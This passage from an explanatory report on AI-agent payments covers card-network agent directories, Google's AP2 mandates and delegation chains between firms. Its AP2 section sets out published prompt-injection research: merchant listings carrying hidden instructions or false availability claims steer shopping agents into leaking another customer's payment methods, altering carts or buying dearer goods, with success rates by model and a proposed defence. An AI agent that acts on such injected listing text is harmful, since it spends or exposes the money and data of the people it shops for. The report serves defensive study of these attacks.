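Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, is similar. Lohe and Allen explain that it also builds on Web Bot Auth and requires agents to register, use nonces and mark each request as browsing or paying. Mastercard runs its own directory of keys. A merchant that already recognises Visa's agents therefore needs little new cryptography to recognise Mastercard's, but it must also trust Mastercard's vetting.

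Mastercard pays more visible attention than Visa to what the buyer wanted. Its guide for merchants includes a test in which the merchant's system records a buyer's intent and must then reject any purchase outside it. If the clinics' recorded intent was to buy gloves for up to $1,000, the system should reject an order for a laptop. Visa's signatures can also include limits, so the two schemes may differ less in practice than their documents suggest.

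American Express also plans to build on Web Bot Auth. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for purchases by agents, uses HTTP Message Signatures too, according to UCP's *Message Signatures*. So the industry is close to agreeing on how an agent should sign a request, but it hasn't yet agreed on whose list of approved agents a merchant should accept.

### How three networks plan to share approvals

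An operator that wants its agent recognised everywhere currently has to apply to each network separately. The know-your-agent framework that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced on 10 September 2026 could change that. The companies are working through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026).

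TechNode's *Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments* (2026) lists three areas of work the companies have agreed on: tracing the operator behind an agent, setting shared requirements for certification, and continuously monitoring transactions. Each company keeps its own process for approving agents and managing risk. Visa also keeps its Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard its Verifiable Intent and Ant its Agentic Mobile Protocol. In November Mastercard and Ant announced progress in verifying agents' identity and authorisation in Asia, according to Thailand Business News' *Mastercard and Ant International Advance Trusted Agentic Commerce in Asia Pacific* (2026).

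Companies will find it hard to recognise one another's agents while each keeps its own approval process. Suppose there are three networks and 100 dishonest operators. The first two networks are strict, and each wrongly approves 5 of every 100 dishonest applicants. The third is lax and approves 30. The table shows how many of the 100 operators could reach merchants on the first network if each applies wherever approval would be useful and the networks err independently.

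| Arrangement | Dishonest operators that reach the first network's merchants |
|---|---|
| Each network accepts only agents it has approved | 5 |
| Each network automatically accepts the others' agents | 37 |
| The first network repeats the checks on the others' agents | 5 |

The number rises from 5 to 37 under automatic acceptance, even though the first network checks its own applicants as carefully as before. Most of the extra operators come through the lax network. Repeating every check brings the number back to 5, but an honest operator then has to be vetted several times, so the framework saves it very little.

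As a compromise, the networks could share certification requirements, and the first would accept an approval from the third only if the third had applied the same rules. Someone would have to check that it had, since Danske's Estonian branch also had good rules on paper. The networks could examine samples of one another's files, or send false applications as the shell-company researchers did.

The card networks would also need a rule for removals. If Mastercard drops an operator for fraud, Visa's merchants should hear about it before the operator's next order. Tracing operators would let a network recognise a removed firm that came back with a new agent and key.

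With mutual recognition, the wholesaler relies on one more party to vouch for an agent. If Mastercard recognised an agent because Visa had, and the agent's order turns out to be false, the wholesaler may struggle to find out whether Mastercard, Visa or the operator failed to check.

### The BILL and Billtrust pilot

In October 2026 Visa began a live test with BILL, whose software businesses use to pay their bills, and Billtrust, which runs websites where suppliers collect payment. Normally a buyer's employee has to log in to such a site and enter the card details. Here is how an invoice gets paid in the pilot:

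1. The buyer approves the invoice.
2. BILL's agent starts the payment on the supplier's site.
3. Billtrust uses the Trusted Agent Protocol to check the agent's identity and authority.
4. The agent pays with a card token, so the companies don't need to share a login.

Nobody has to authenticate the payment when the agent makes it (Business Standard, *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*, 2026). A person has still made the main decision, because the agent pays only invoices that the buyer has already approved (Bramwell, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, 2026).

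The pilot is processing real payments from start to finish, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、法人決済自動化に向けた3つの新機能を発表 AI分析や不正対策・自動決済実証を推進* (2026). Neither that report nor Daly's a month later gives the number of payments, their value or the share that failed. The pilot shows that the parts work together, but not yet that the protocol reduces fraud or false declines.

It is also an easy case because BILL and Billtrust know each other, the invoice fixes the amount and the supplier, and the buyer has already agreed to pay. The glove wholesaler, by contrast, may receive an order from an operator it has never heard of, for goods that nobody has yet approved. Daly thinks the current pilots are far from having agents choose suppliers and negotiate terms on their own. Lianlian's agent did find its own supplier, but it bought only one sample. Brodsky expects that people will have to approve agents'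 payments in advance until payment firms build checks like Visa's into their fraud systems.

### Are card networks becoming gatekeepers?

VentureBeat has raised the concern that Visa now decides which agents merchants can easily trust. Visa might favour large technology companies over start-ups, or come under pressure to keep out competitors and politically controversial firms. Antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe were already examining Visa's conduct in card payments.

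Visa replies that it is building an open system. Forestell stresses that the protocol uses existing web technology and can work alongside other companies' protocols. Birwadker wants industry bodies to set the core standards. Visa has also introduced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a service that lets agents pay over several card networks, as Axios reported in *Visa unveils AI agent payment platform* (2026).

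These are good answers to the fear that Visa will lock merchants into its own technology, but they don't address the complaint about the list. Anyone can read the code and write software that signs requests correctly, but merchants who rely on Visa's directory will reject the signature until Visa adds the agent's key. A choice of card networks also helps an operator only after somebody has approved its agent.

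A better argument in Visa's favour is that a central check can help small operators. If Visa vets a two-person firm once and thousands of merchants accept the result, each merchant saves the $500 from the previous section's example and the firm gets a chance to sell its service. Whether this happens depends on what Visa charges, how long the vetting takes and whom Visa turns away, and Visa declined to answer questions about these things.

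Merchants can also reduce Visa's power by accepting other evidence. The wholesaler could let in an unlisted agent that signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, limit it to small prepaid orders, and relax the limit as the operator builds a record. This takes some effort, and many merchants will probably use whatever settings their security provider offers. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot defences. In its toolkit, Cloudflare also advises merchants to treat unsigned visitors that look automated as highly suspect.

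Such settings would reduce false declines for listed agents but could increase them for honest, unlisted ones. They would also give a dishonest operator a strong reason to get onto the list, since its agent would then face fewer checks. The wholesaler would do better to let listed agents see its pages but keep its ordinary fraud checks at checkout.

Operators would have less to fear from a gatekeeper that published its criteria and fees and explained its refusals. An operator that Visa removes may lose access to many merchants overnight, so it would also benefit from an explanation and a chance to appeal. A long notice period, like the 90 days Britain requires for payment contracts, would work less well because a network that has found fraud needs to act sooner.

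## Google's Agent Payments Protocol: what a signed authorisation proves

A merchant can use Visa's directory to identify an agent, but also needs to know whether the buyer authorised the purchase. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets merchants check this using signed mandates.

AP2 began with three mandates. The intent mandate recorded what the buyer asked for, the cart mandate recorded the goods and their price, and the payment mandate authorised the charge. The current version has two types, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be open, meaning the buyer has only set conditions, or closed, meaning it applies to one finished order. Open mandates replace the old intent mandate, and the closed Checkout Mandate replaces the old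 cart mandate.

### Buying one pair of shoes

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of a limited-edition gold trainer in a women's size 9, which costs $199 at one named shop. Suppose a shopper wants a pair but doesn't want to wait at her computer for it to come into stock.

1. She describes the shoe to her agent. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate (this shoe, one pair, this shop) and an open Payment Mandate (up to $200, to this shop).
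2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, shows her both drafts. She approves them with a fingerprint, the app signs them, and she gets on with her day.
3. The agent finds the shoe and goes to the checkout. The shop signs a record of the order, with the price and the terms for delivery and returns.
4. The agent fills in a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for that order and signs them with its own key.
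5. The agent sends both Payment Mandates to the credential provider, for instance the digital wallet that holds her card. The credential provider compares $199 with her limit and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop confirms that this is the order it signed and that it meets her conditions. Its payment processor charges the card, and the shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

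The trusted surface has to run ordinary code, without a language model. Otherwise someone might trick the model into showing the user one order and signing another.

| Record | Who signs it | What it fixes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout record | Shop | The shoe, $199, delivery and returns | Shop, when the mandate comes back |
| Open Checkout Mandate | Trusted surface, for the shopper | Which shoe, how many, which shop, which agent | Shop |
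| Open Payment Mandate | Trusted surface, for the shopper | Up to $200, which payee, which agent | Credential provider, payment processor |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Agent | This exact checkout record | Shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Agent | $199, this shop and this card, for the same checkout record | Credential provider, payment processor |

Both closed mandates contain the same fingerprint of the shop's checkout record, which ties them to that one order. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's private key. In the example, the open mandates also expire after an hour.

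The purchase is simpler if the shopper is present. She sees and approves the finished order, and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates for her, so she needs no open mandates. If she is absent and the shop can't tell whether an order meets her conditions, the shop returns an error, and she can then approve the order herself.

The shop doesn't need to see her $200 limit, which is in the Payment Mandate. If it knew she would pay $200, it would have little reason to offer her the shoe for $150.

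### Whose signature is it?

AP2 allows two ways of signing for the shopper. In one, an outside issuer gives her wallet a credential, and the wallet signs with her key. In the other, the agent's operator shows her the order in its app, asks for her consent, and signs with its own key.

The documentation's shoe example uses the operator's key. The signature on the open mandates is then the operator's statement that the buyer agreed, and a careless or dishonest operator could sign without asking her. The shop therefore has to decide whether to trust each operator. With a wallet credential, one issuer can cover purchases through many agents, so the shop has fewer parties to judge, though it still has to watch for lax issuers.

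When one company orders from another, none of the standard fields in a mandate shows whether the employee who approved the order is authorised to buy on the buyer's behalf. A receptionist at the dental clinics who has no such authority could still approve an order for 400 cases of gloves, and the signature would be valid.

### Evidence for a dispute

Suppose the shopper says she never ordered the shoes. The shop can produce the Checkout Mandates and its receipt, and the credential provider can produce the Payment Mandates and the payment receipt. Anyone who has all of these documents can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that the documents belong to one purchase. Together they show what she agreed to, what the shop offered, what the agent accepted and how much the card was charged.

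This is better evidence than most online shops have today. If she claims that she set a limit of $150, the open Payment Mandate shows whether she did. But AP2 doesn't specify how long the parties must keep these records, how a bank would obtain them or who wins the dispute (a later section covers who bears the loss). The card issuer may have only the Payment Mandate, which doesn't list the goods.

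Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to make this evidence portable. FIDO's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, calls it the evidence layer. Verifiable Intent ties the shopper to a key, often stored on her own device, records the limits she set, and lets each party see only the part of the record it needs. It works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it.

Kaushik expects shops, networks and card issuers to check this record during a purchase. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) classifies it as an audit record, which helps to settle a dispute but can't prevent the charge. An issuer that checked it in time could refuse a $250 charge against a $200 limit, but a bad purchase for $190 would pass the same check and look fine in the records afterwards.

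### The move to the FIDO Alliance

On 28 April 2026 Google handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. The alliance assigned both to a payments working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how agents authenticate themselves. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) points out that the donation also helps Google stay deeply embedded in the field. The version of AP2 that Google released at the same time added support for purchases made while the buyer is absent.

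AP2 is still at an early stage. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), described it as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026. It has since gained some ground as an optional extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension takes effect only when both the shop and the agent's platform support it.

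EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents' card payments. The framework would let the parties to a payment see what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely share today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still calling for open standards on verified authorisation in September, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). For now, the glove wholesaler should expect many agents to arrive without a mandate.

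### Every agent is a potential attacker

AP2's designers don't assume that agents are trustworthy. The security section of the AP2 documentation starts from the premise that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. AP2 therefore tries to limit what a tricked agent can do. The buyer can restrict:

- the goods and the quantity;
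- the shops that may sell them and the payees that may receive the money;
- the card or account;
- the amount of each payment, the number of payments and their dates;
- the total over several payments.

Firms that verify the mandates check these limits with ordinary code and must refuse an order if they don't recognise one of the limits.

The limit on total spending matters most for repeat orders. Suppose the clinics let an agent spend up to $200 a month for a year. Without a total limit, it could spend $2,400, but a total limit of $1,000 would stop it after five orders of $200. Deutsche Bank had no such limit for Epstein's lawyer. The limit works only if the firm checking the payments keeps a running total of them.

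AP2 also forbids an agent from approving a second order under the same mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. The agent's operator has to enforce this rule in code that the language model can't alter. Credential providers and card networks may also refuse duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

These limits protect a buyer more when she writes them narrowly. In the shoe example, a trick could cost the shopper at most one extra dollar, because the agent may buy only that shoe, from that shop, for up to $200. If she had asked for any good running shoes under $200, the agent could spend nearly $200 on a terrible pair. Buyers use agents partly to avoid specifying everything in advance, so many mandates will probably be broad.

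### Testing AP2 with a dishonest merchant

Debi and colleagues published the first prompt-injection attacks on AP2 earlier in 2026. They ran ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, with one Google model. They did no comparison runs without an attack and tested no defence. Even ten successes in ten trials would have been compatible with a true success rate of about 72 per cent, so the study shows that such attacks can work but gives little evidence of how often they do.

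Louck and colleagues followed in September 2026 with a much larger study. Their threat model assumes that the shopper, the operator's software and the credential provider are all honest, but that a dishonest merchant has got into the marketplace. The merchant controls the wording of its own product listings but can't touch the shopper's request, her wallet or the language model. The researchers ran Google's sample AP2 software on their own computers, with 51 fictional customers, and tried three kinds of attack through the product descriptions.

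| Target | What the agent does | Google model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential lookup | Fetches another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
| Cart | Builds an order that differs from the listing | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| Choice | Picks the dearer of two genuine products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The sample agents use the first model by default, and the second is its successor. The third figure therefore describes a different model from the other two. The attack on the model's choice succeeded only 23.3 per cent of the time against the older model.

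The researchers also improved the wording of their attacks over three rounds. The credential attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time in the first round, 60 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the third. Real attackers would revise their wording too, so the final figures are a fair test of how well the agents resist a persistent attacker. They don't measure how often a shopper would encounter such an attack.

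### An instruction or a false fact

The attacks on the credential lookup and the cart put instructions in the product description. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that turn up in web pages. The attack on the agent's choice uses a false claim about the products, such as which ones are available, instead of an instruction. The agent draws its own conclusion from that claim.

One version of Google's open model Gemma 4 leaked another customer's payment methods in only 5 per cent of trials but chose the more expensive product in 67 per cent. A filter can't simply remove claims about availability, because they are useful when true. If a shoe has sold out, a good agent should look for another.

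The attack on the agent's choice worked on all seventeen Google models in the study, with success rates from 23.3 to 73.3 per cent. Larger models were no safer. The attack succeeded 62 and 67 per cent of the time against two of Google's more capable Pro models, and 41 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in only 1.2 per cent of trials. Otherwise, it declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, asked the merchant about availability, or suggested a third product. This suggests that developers can train models to resist, but a buyer can't easily tell which models do. In the credential test, two models with the same price per word each leaked in at least 85 per cent of trials, and Google made one of the most resistant models as well as one of the least resistant.

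The weakness isn't specific to AP2. The attack on the agent's choice succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on one unrelated agent system and 29 of 30 on another. Without the false claim, neither system made the choice the attacker wanted in the same number of runs. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim all eight times when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but when the assistant read it on a web page, the strongest wordings worked in all 12 trials. The samples are small, but a filter on what users type gives little protection against what shops write on their pages.

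### Why the signatures stayed valid

Each attack got past the signatures for a different reason.

The credential lookup happens before there is a cart, so there is no mandate to check yet. The leaked data was a label for a fictional customer's card, which the agent obtained with an ordinary request to the wallet.

The cart attack altered the order before anyone signed it. Everyone, including the merchant, then signed the same wrong order, so the fingerprints matched. A signature would have exposed a change made after signing.

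In the attack on the agent's choice, the false claim was in the listing. The order was accurate, because the shop sold that product at that price. No mandate includes the agent's reasoning.

The sample agent in these tests, which was for shoppers who stay and approve the order, also set no limits. Google's sample agent for absent shoppers sets a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount, so Louck and colleagues applied those two limits to altered orders from 27 models.

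| What the attack changed | Altered orders | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the money to another payee | 634 | The payee list blocked all of them |
| Raised the price from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum of $349 blocked all of them |
| Added an item at the same total | 597 | The maximum blocked none |
| Promoted a dearer product | 567 | A tight maximum blocked all, a generous one did not |

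AP2's limits therefore work well when someone fills them in and sets them tightly. The researchers haven't yet run a live test of the attack on the agent's choice when the shopper is absent.

### What the defence can block

Louck and colleagues also built a defence, A-VIP, which adds three checks to AP2.

The first stops the agent from supplying the customer's identifier. The wallet instead identifies the customer from her login and issues a token that can be used only once, with one merchant and for one cart. The agent therefore cannot name a different customer, however the merchant words its listing.

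The second compares the cart with a copy of the listing, saved when the agent displayed the products. Every item must have been in the listing at that price, the quantity must fit the shopper's request, the total must add up, and the money must go to the merchant that showed the product. This is arithmetic, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker, but it depends on the operator's software saving an accurate copy.

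In the researchers' tests, these two checks blocked the credential and cart attacks with no false alarms. A scanner that reads the merchant's text wrongly flagged 12 per cent of harmless text in one test, and attackers who reworded their instructions got most of the cart attacks past it. The researchers keep the scanner only as a backup.

A-VIP can't block the attack on the agent's choice. Its first two checks correctly accepted all 68 orders in which that attack had succeeded, because each order matched its listing. The third check flagged all 68 for the shopper to confirm. It does this when she has set no budget and the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits her request.

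The software also interrupts shoppers who want the more expensive product. The researchers tested 24 such legitimate requests, and the software asked for confirmation on all 16 that had no budget and on none of the 8 that did. They conclude that stating a budget removes the extra questions without weakening the protection, but it does seem to weaken it. If the shopper sets a budget of $200 and a false claim moves the agent from a $120 shoe to a $190 one, the software doesn't ask for confirmation. It also doesn't ask if the attacker's product costs no more than the cheapest alternative, and it doesn't protect a shopper who confirms everything without reading.

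Google has accepted the credential leak as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. The leak still worked on the current sample software when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Authorised but unwanted

One of AP2's stated aims is to let a merchant be sure that an agent's request reflects what the user wants. A mandate proves only that the buyer, or an operator speaking for her, agreed to the order or to conditions that the order meets. A buyer who sets conditions and leaves may not want everything that meets them. A buyer who is present may approve an order only because her agent has falsely told her that a cheaper shoe is no longer available.

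The same could happen with the gloves. Suppose the clinics authorise up to 500 cases of nitrile gloves within a generous budget. Their agent reads a false claim on a comparison site that the wholesaler has withdrawn its standard line, so it orders 400 cases of the premium line. The wholesaler did nothing wrong and holds a complete set of valid mandates, which include the order but not the web page that led to it.

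The wholesaler knows what the clinics usually buy. If they have ordered 20 cases of standard gloves a month for two years, it could use AP2's error message to send the order back for a person to approve. If the request only repeated the total, the buyer would probably approve it without much thought. A note that the standard gloves are in stock at half the price would give the buyer a reason to reconsider. But the wholesaler earns more on the premium gloves, so it has little incentive to add that note unless it expects to lose the money in a dispute.

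## The Hyundai Card pilot: authority passed between firms and sub-agents

AP2's example has one shopper, one agent and one shop. In a large company, an employee sets the limits, an agent acts within them, a bank moves the money, and the agent may hand part of the job to other agents. In November 2026 Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, finished testing a simple version of this arrangement with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain business.

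The agents' job was to keep enough euros in an account, a routine treasury task. Business Standard's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* (2026) describes how the agents moved money between two imaginary foreign subsidiaries.

1. The receiving subsidiary's balance fell below a set level.
2. Hyundai Card's agent checked both subsidiaries' balances and compared exchange rates from different banks.
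3. It asked Kinexys's agent to convert the money and transfer it.
4. Kinexys's agent checked the other agent's identity and its authority to make this request.
5. Kinexys's agent then carried out the trade, referred it to a person or refused it.

Hyundai Card granted the authority through a mandate that it signed digitally and could change. Daly reports that the euro account was in Frankfurt, and that Kinexys's agent had to compare the request with the mandate before it could act. Rizhok (2026), in *JPMorgan тестує фінансові операції між ШІ-агентами без участі людей*, gives the example of an agent allowed to transfer up to $5 million, where the system automatically refuses anything larger.

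The test was easy. No real money moved, and each side had one agent. Hyundai Card designed the scenarios and the rules on authority, but Kinexys built both the agents and the checks, so the bank was vetting an agent it had built for a partner it already knew. The test shows that a bank can run such checks before a trade, but not how well they would work on a stranger's agent or on one that someone had tricked.

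The companies hope to test several agents together in the first half of 2027 and see whether the agents can negotiate with and pay one another directly. J.P. Morgan has given no date for a commercial service. Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys told CNBC that the technology was not the biggest hurdle, and pointed to questions of accountability.

### Adding a sub-agent and a second firm

Suppose Hyundai Card used this arrangement for real trades, and its treasury agent passed some of the work on. The limits here are invented.

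| Who gives authority | Who receives it | Most per day | Valid for | May pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Card's treasurer | Treasury agent | €5 million | A month | Yes |
| Treasury agent | Sub-agent for the Frankfurt account | €2 million | A day | Yes, once |
| Sub-agent | Agent of an outside currency firm | €500,000 | Two hours | No |

The currency firm's agent now asks the bank to convert €400,000. The bank has never dealt with this firm, so it has to work back to the treasurer and ask the same things at every link:

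- which organisation stands behind the party that gave the authority, and which behind the party that received it;
- whether the giver had the right to pass authority on;
- whether the new permission stays within the old one;
- whether the permission has expired;
- whether anyone has withdrawn it.

A bank that skips a link in the chain can miss a mistake. Suppose the sub-agent, whose own limit is €2 million, gives the currency firm's agent a limit of €3 million. The permission has a valid signature and is below the treasurer's €5 million, so a bank that checked only the two ends of the chain would accept it. To catch the mistake, the bank has to compare the €3 million with the sub-agent's limit.

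*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, says that each step of delegation must narrow the set of permitted actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that some agents need a limit on delegation itself. An agent may be good at buying euros but poor at judging which other agents can be trusted to buy them, so it might have to consult an outside verifier before it passes the job on.

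Even if each sub-agent gets a smaller limit than the agent that created it, their combined trades can exceed the original limit. The treasury agent could create ten sub-agents with limits of €2 million a day each, which would together allow €20 million a day. To enforce the treasurer's €5 million limit, the bank or Hyundai Card has to add up the trades of all the sub-agents.

### Tools for checking a chain

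To identify an organisation, the bank could start with its legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that companies use in financial markets. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees these codes, has added a digitally signed version called the verifiable LEI (vLEI). The foundation approves issuers, which check a company before giving it a vLEI. People with named roles at the company can hold credentials linked to its vLEI. The bank could follow the signatures from Hyundai Card's treasurer to the company and then to the foundation.

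This would help establish whether the receptionist who approved 400 cases of gloves is allowed to buy anything for the clinics, which AP2 leaves open. But a vLEI doesn't name a company's ultimate owner, and a lax issuer would weaken it just as lax formation firms weaken company registers.

Software commonly passes on limited permissions through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screen where a user can let an app see their calendar. If the user agrees, a server gives the app an access token that lists what the app may do and when the permission ends. The calendar service checks the token before showing anything. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one such step well but can't link several into a chain. The bank could check the token that the currency firm's agent presents, but could not trace it back to the treasurer.

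Many companies don't yet give each agent its own credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent ran them on shared keys, which are passwords for software. If five agents share a key, the bank can't tell which of them placed a trade, and Hyundai Card can't cut one off without cutting off the other four.

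Under KYAPay, a protocol from the payments start-up Skyfire, an agent gives the seller a signed token that identifies the agent, the platform it runs on and the person or business behind it. A token can also authorize payment. The glove wholesaler could use KYAPay to check the buyer and collect its money, but it would be relying on the token's issuer to have vetted the clinics.

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) deals more directly with delegation. Vouched, an identity-verification company, donated the specification to an industry standards body in March 2026. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, each delegation becomes a credential that shows the scope of the authority granted and any tampering. Firms can verify these credentials without a prior arrangement with each other, but they still have to decide whose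 credentials to trust.

KYA-OS has three levels. Level 1 works with firms' existing login systems. Level 2 adds delegation by credential and support for withdrawing credentials, and Level 3 adds audit records that nobody can alter. A bank told only that an agent "supports KYA-OS" should ask which level it supports, because a Level 1 agent may have no standard way to show that its authority still holds. A task force is still refining the specification, and the early demonstrations were of consumer purchases.

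The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on agent identity. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In April, Otsuka and colleagues cited a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre that set out five areas of focus but gave no guidance on implementation. They compared ten standards and guidance documents and found that none covered an agent's identity from enrolment to retirement. They also judged that none addressed chains of several delegations at all. KYA-OS, which aims to fill that gap, was not among the ten.

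### A limit that changed during the negotiation

Withdrawing authority is harder than granting it, because the change has to reach everyone who might act on the old permission. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lets its procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation with a supplier's agent over several days. Partway through, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

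Suppose the agreed price is $16,000. Most of the obvious checks would pass.

| Check before closing | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the company really grant this authority? | Pass, because it did grant $20,000 |
| Is $16,000 within the limit the agent holds? | Pass |
| Has the permission expired? | Pass, unless it was shorter than the negotiation |
| Is $20,000 still the limit? | Fail, because the limit is now $10,000 |

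Only checking the limit again just before the agent commits is sure to catch the mistake. Ordinary software should do this check, since a language model might repeat the figure from earlier in the negotiation. The supplier can't do it alone because it can't see into the buyer's access system, but it could if the buyer let suppliers look up whether a mandate was still current.

In the Hyundai Card test, the accepting firm, Kinexys, made the check at the right moment, because its agent compared each request with the mandate before trading. The agent would have caught a lowered limit if the change had reached the copy of the mandate it was using.

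Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents confirm the terms before closing, and that marketplaces add a cooling-off period. A manager could then review the confirmed terms and have time to object. The delay matters more for some transactions than others. 홍 (2026), in *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증*, reports a separate test in July in which Hyundai Motor's American company sent $20,000 to its Mexican company in seven minutes on average, using a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency. A one-hour cooling-off period would eliminate most of that speed. The glove wholesaler, however, could reserve the cases at two in the morning and wait for the clinics to open, since delivery isn't due until Thursday.

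In a longer chain, one withdrawal of authority has to cancel several permissions. If Hyundai Card cuts the treasury agent's limit to €1 million at noon, the sub-agent still holds a permission for €2 million that runs until midnight. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers, which would cancel permissions along the whole chain if an agent's behaviour became suspicious.

The bank could look up every link's current status before each trade. It would then need a rule for when the lookup service is down, such as accepting a €4,000 trade but refusing a €400,000 one. Or each permission could last only ten minutes. A withdrawn permission would then remain usable for ten minutes at most, but an agent working around the clock would have to renew it 144 times a day.

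### When each delegator vouches for the next

Nobody at Hyundai Card could personally check every sub-agent in a long chain. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that each party check the one it hired and pass on the evidence. If agent A gives a task to agent B, and B gives part of it to agent C, then B checks C and passes the evidence to A, which checks B.

1. C does its part and sends B the result with proof of the work.
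2. B checks the work and signs a report on it.
3. B finishes the task and sends A the result, along with all the signed statements.
4. A checks B's own work, and uses the statements to check that B verified C's.

If C had hired agent D, C would have checked D's work first and passed the evidence to B. Tomašev and colleagues call the rule recursive because it can be repeated for any number of agents. Responsibility follows the contracts, so A would complain to B about a mistake by C (a later section covers who pays).

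A correspondent bank relies on its respondent in a similar way.

| Step | Correspondent banking | Recursive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the far end | The respondent vets its own customers | B checks C's work |
| Passing on evidence | The respondent fills in questionnaires and answers queries | B signs a report on each task |
| Checking the middle | The correspondent reviews the respondent's controls | A checks B's work and its report on C |
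| Outside help | Supervisors and auditors examine the respondent | A third party certifies how B monitors others |
| After a bad answer | The correspondent limits or ends the relationship | A rejects the work or holds B liable |

The recursive rule improves on correspondent banking because A gets evidence about each task before accepting the result. New York banks usually asked about an odd payment after it had gone through. B's signature also makes it hard for B to deny later what it reported.

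Signing the report doesn't make it true. Danske's Estonian branch gave American banks false answers in questionnaires, and it could just as easily have signed them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that A has to trust B's ability to verify, and suggest that an outside body certify B's monitoring. The certifier would have to sample B's checks on C, not just read B's policy.

B may also refuse to name C, its supplier, because A might hire C directly next time. Without the name, A would know as little about C as Deutsche Bank knew about the owner FBME wouldn't name.

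Tomašev and colleagues are also mainly concerned with whether C did the work properly. A correspondent bank needs to know who the customer is, because C could do flawless work for a sanctioned owner. The bank in the euro example is also at the opposite end of the chain from A. It receives a request from the last agent and wants to trace the authority back to the treasurer, so reports on finished work won't help unless the permissions come with them.

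Small errors add up along a chain. If each party's report is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all the reports are right 86 per cent of the time in a chain of three and 77 per cent in a chain of five. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Fresh authority would also give the bank a shorter chain to trace.

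### Copies and changes after vetting

The currency firm could run 1,000 copies of its agent on the same credential, whereas a bank that vets a human treasurer knows there is only one of her. If each copy applied the €500,000 limit only to its own trades, the copies could trade €500 million in total. According to Otsuka and colleagues, nobody can enforce a rule of one copy per credential without tying the credential to particular hardware.

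Some systems give every running copy of a program its own short-lived certificate. SPIFFE, the most mature standard of this kind that Otsuka and colleagues examined, checks a running program's properties before issuing it a certificate. Separate certificates help a firm count its copies and shut one down. The check shows that the right program is running, but not what the program will do next.

An operator can also change an agent after vetting while its credential stays the same. Tomašev and colleagues recommend running sensitive tasks in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. The bank could then refuse an agent whose code had changed, but it would still accept an unchanged agent that had just read a malicious instruction on a web page.

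### Records that stop at the firm's edge

Suppose the €400,000 ends up in the wrong account. Hyundai Card's log shows an instruction to pay the Frankfurt account, but the bank's log shows an instruction to pay an account in Madrid. The change happened somewhere inside the currency firm. Neither Hyundai Card nor the bank can see that firm's log, and the firm has a motive to edit it. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain.

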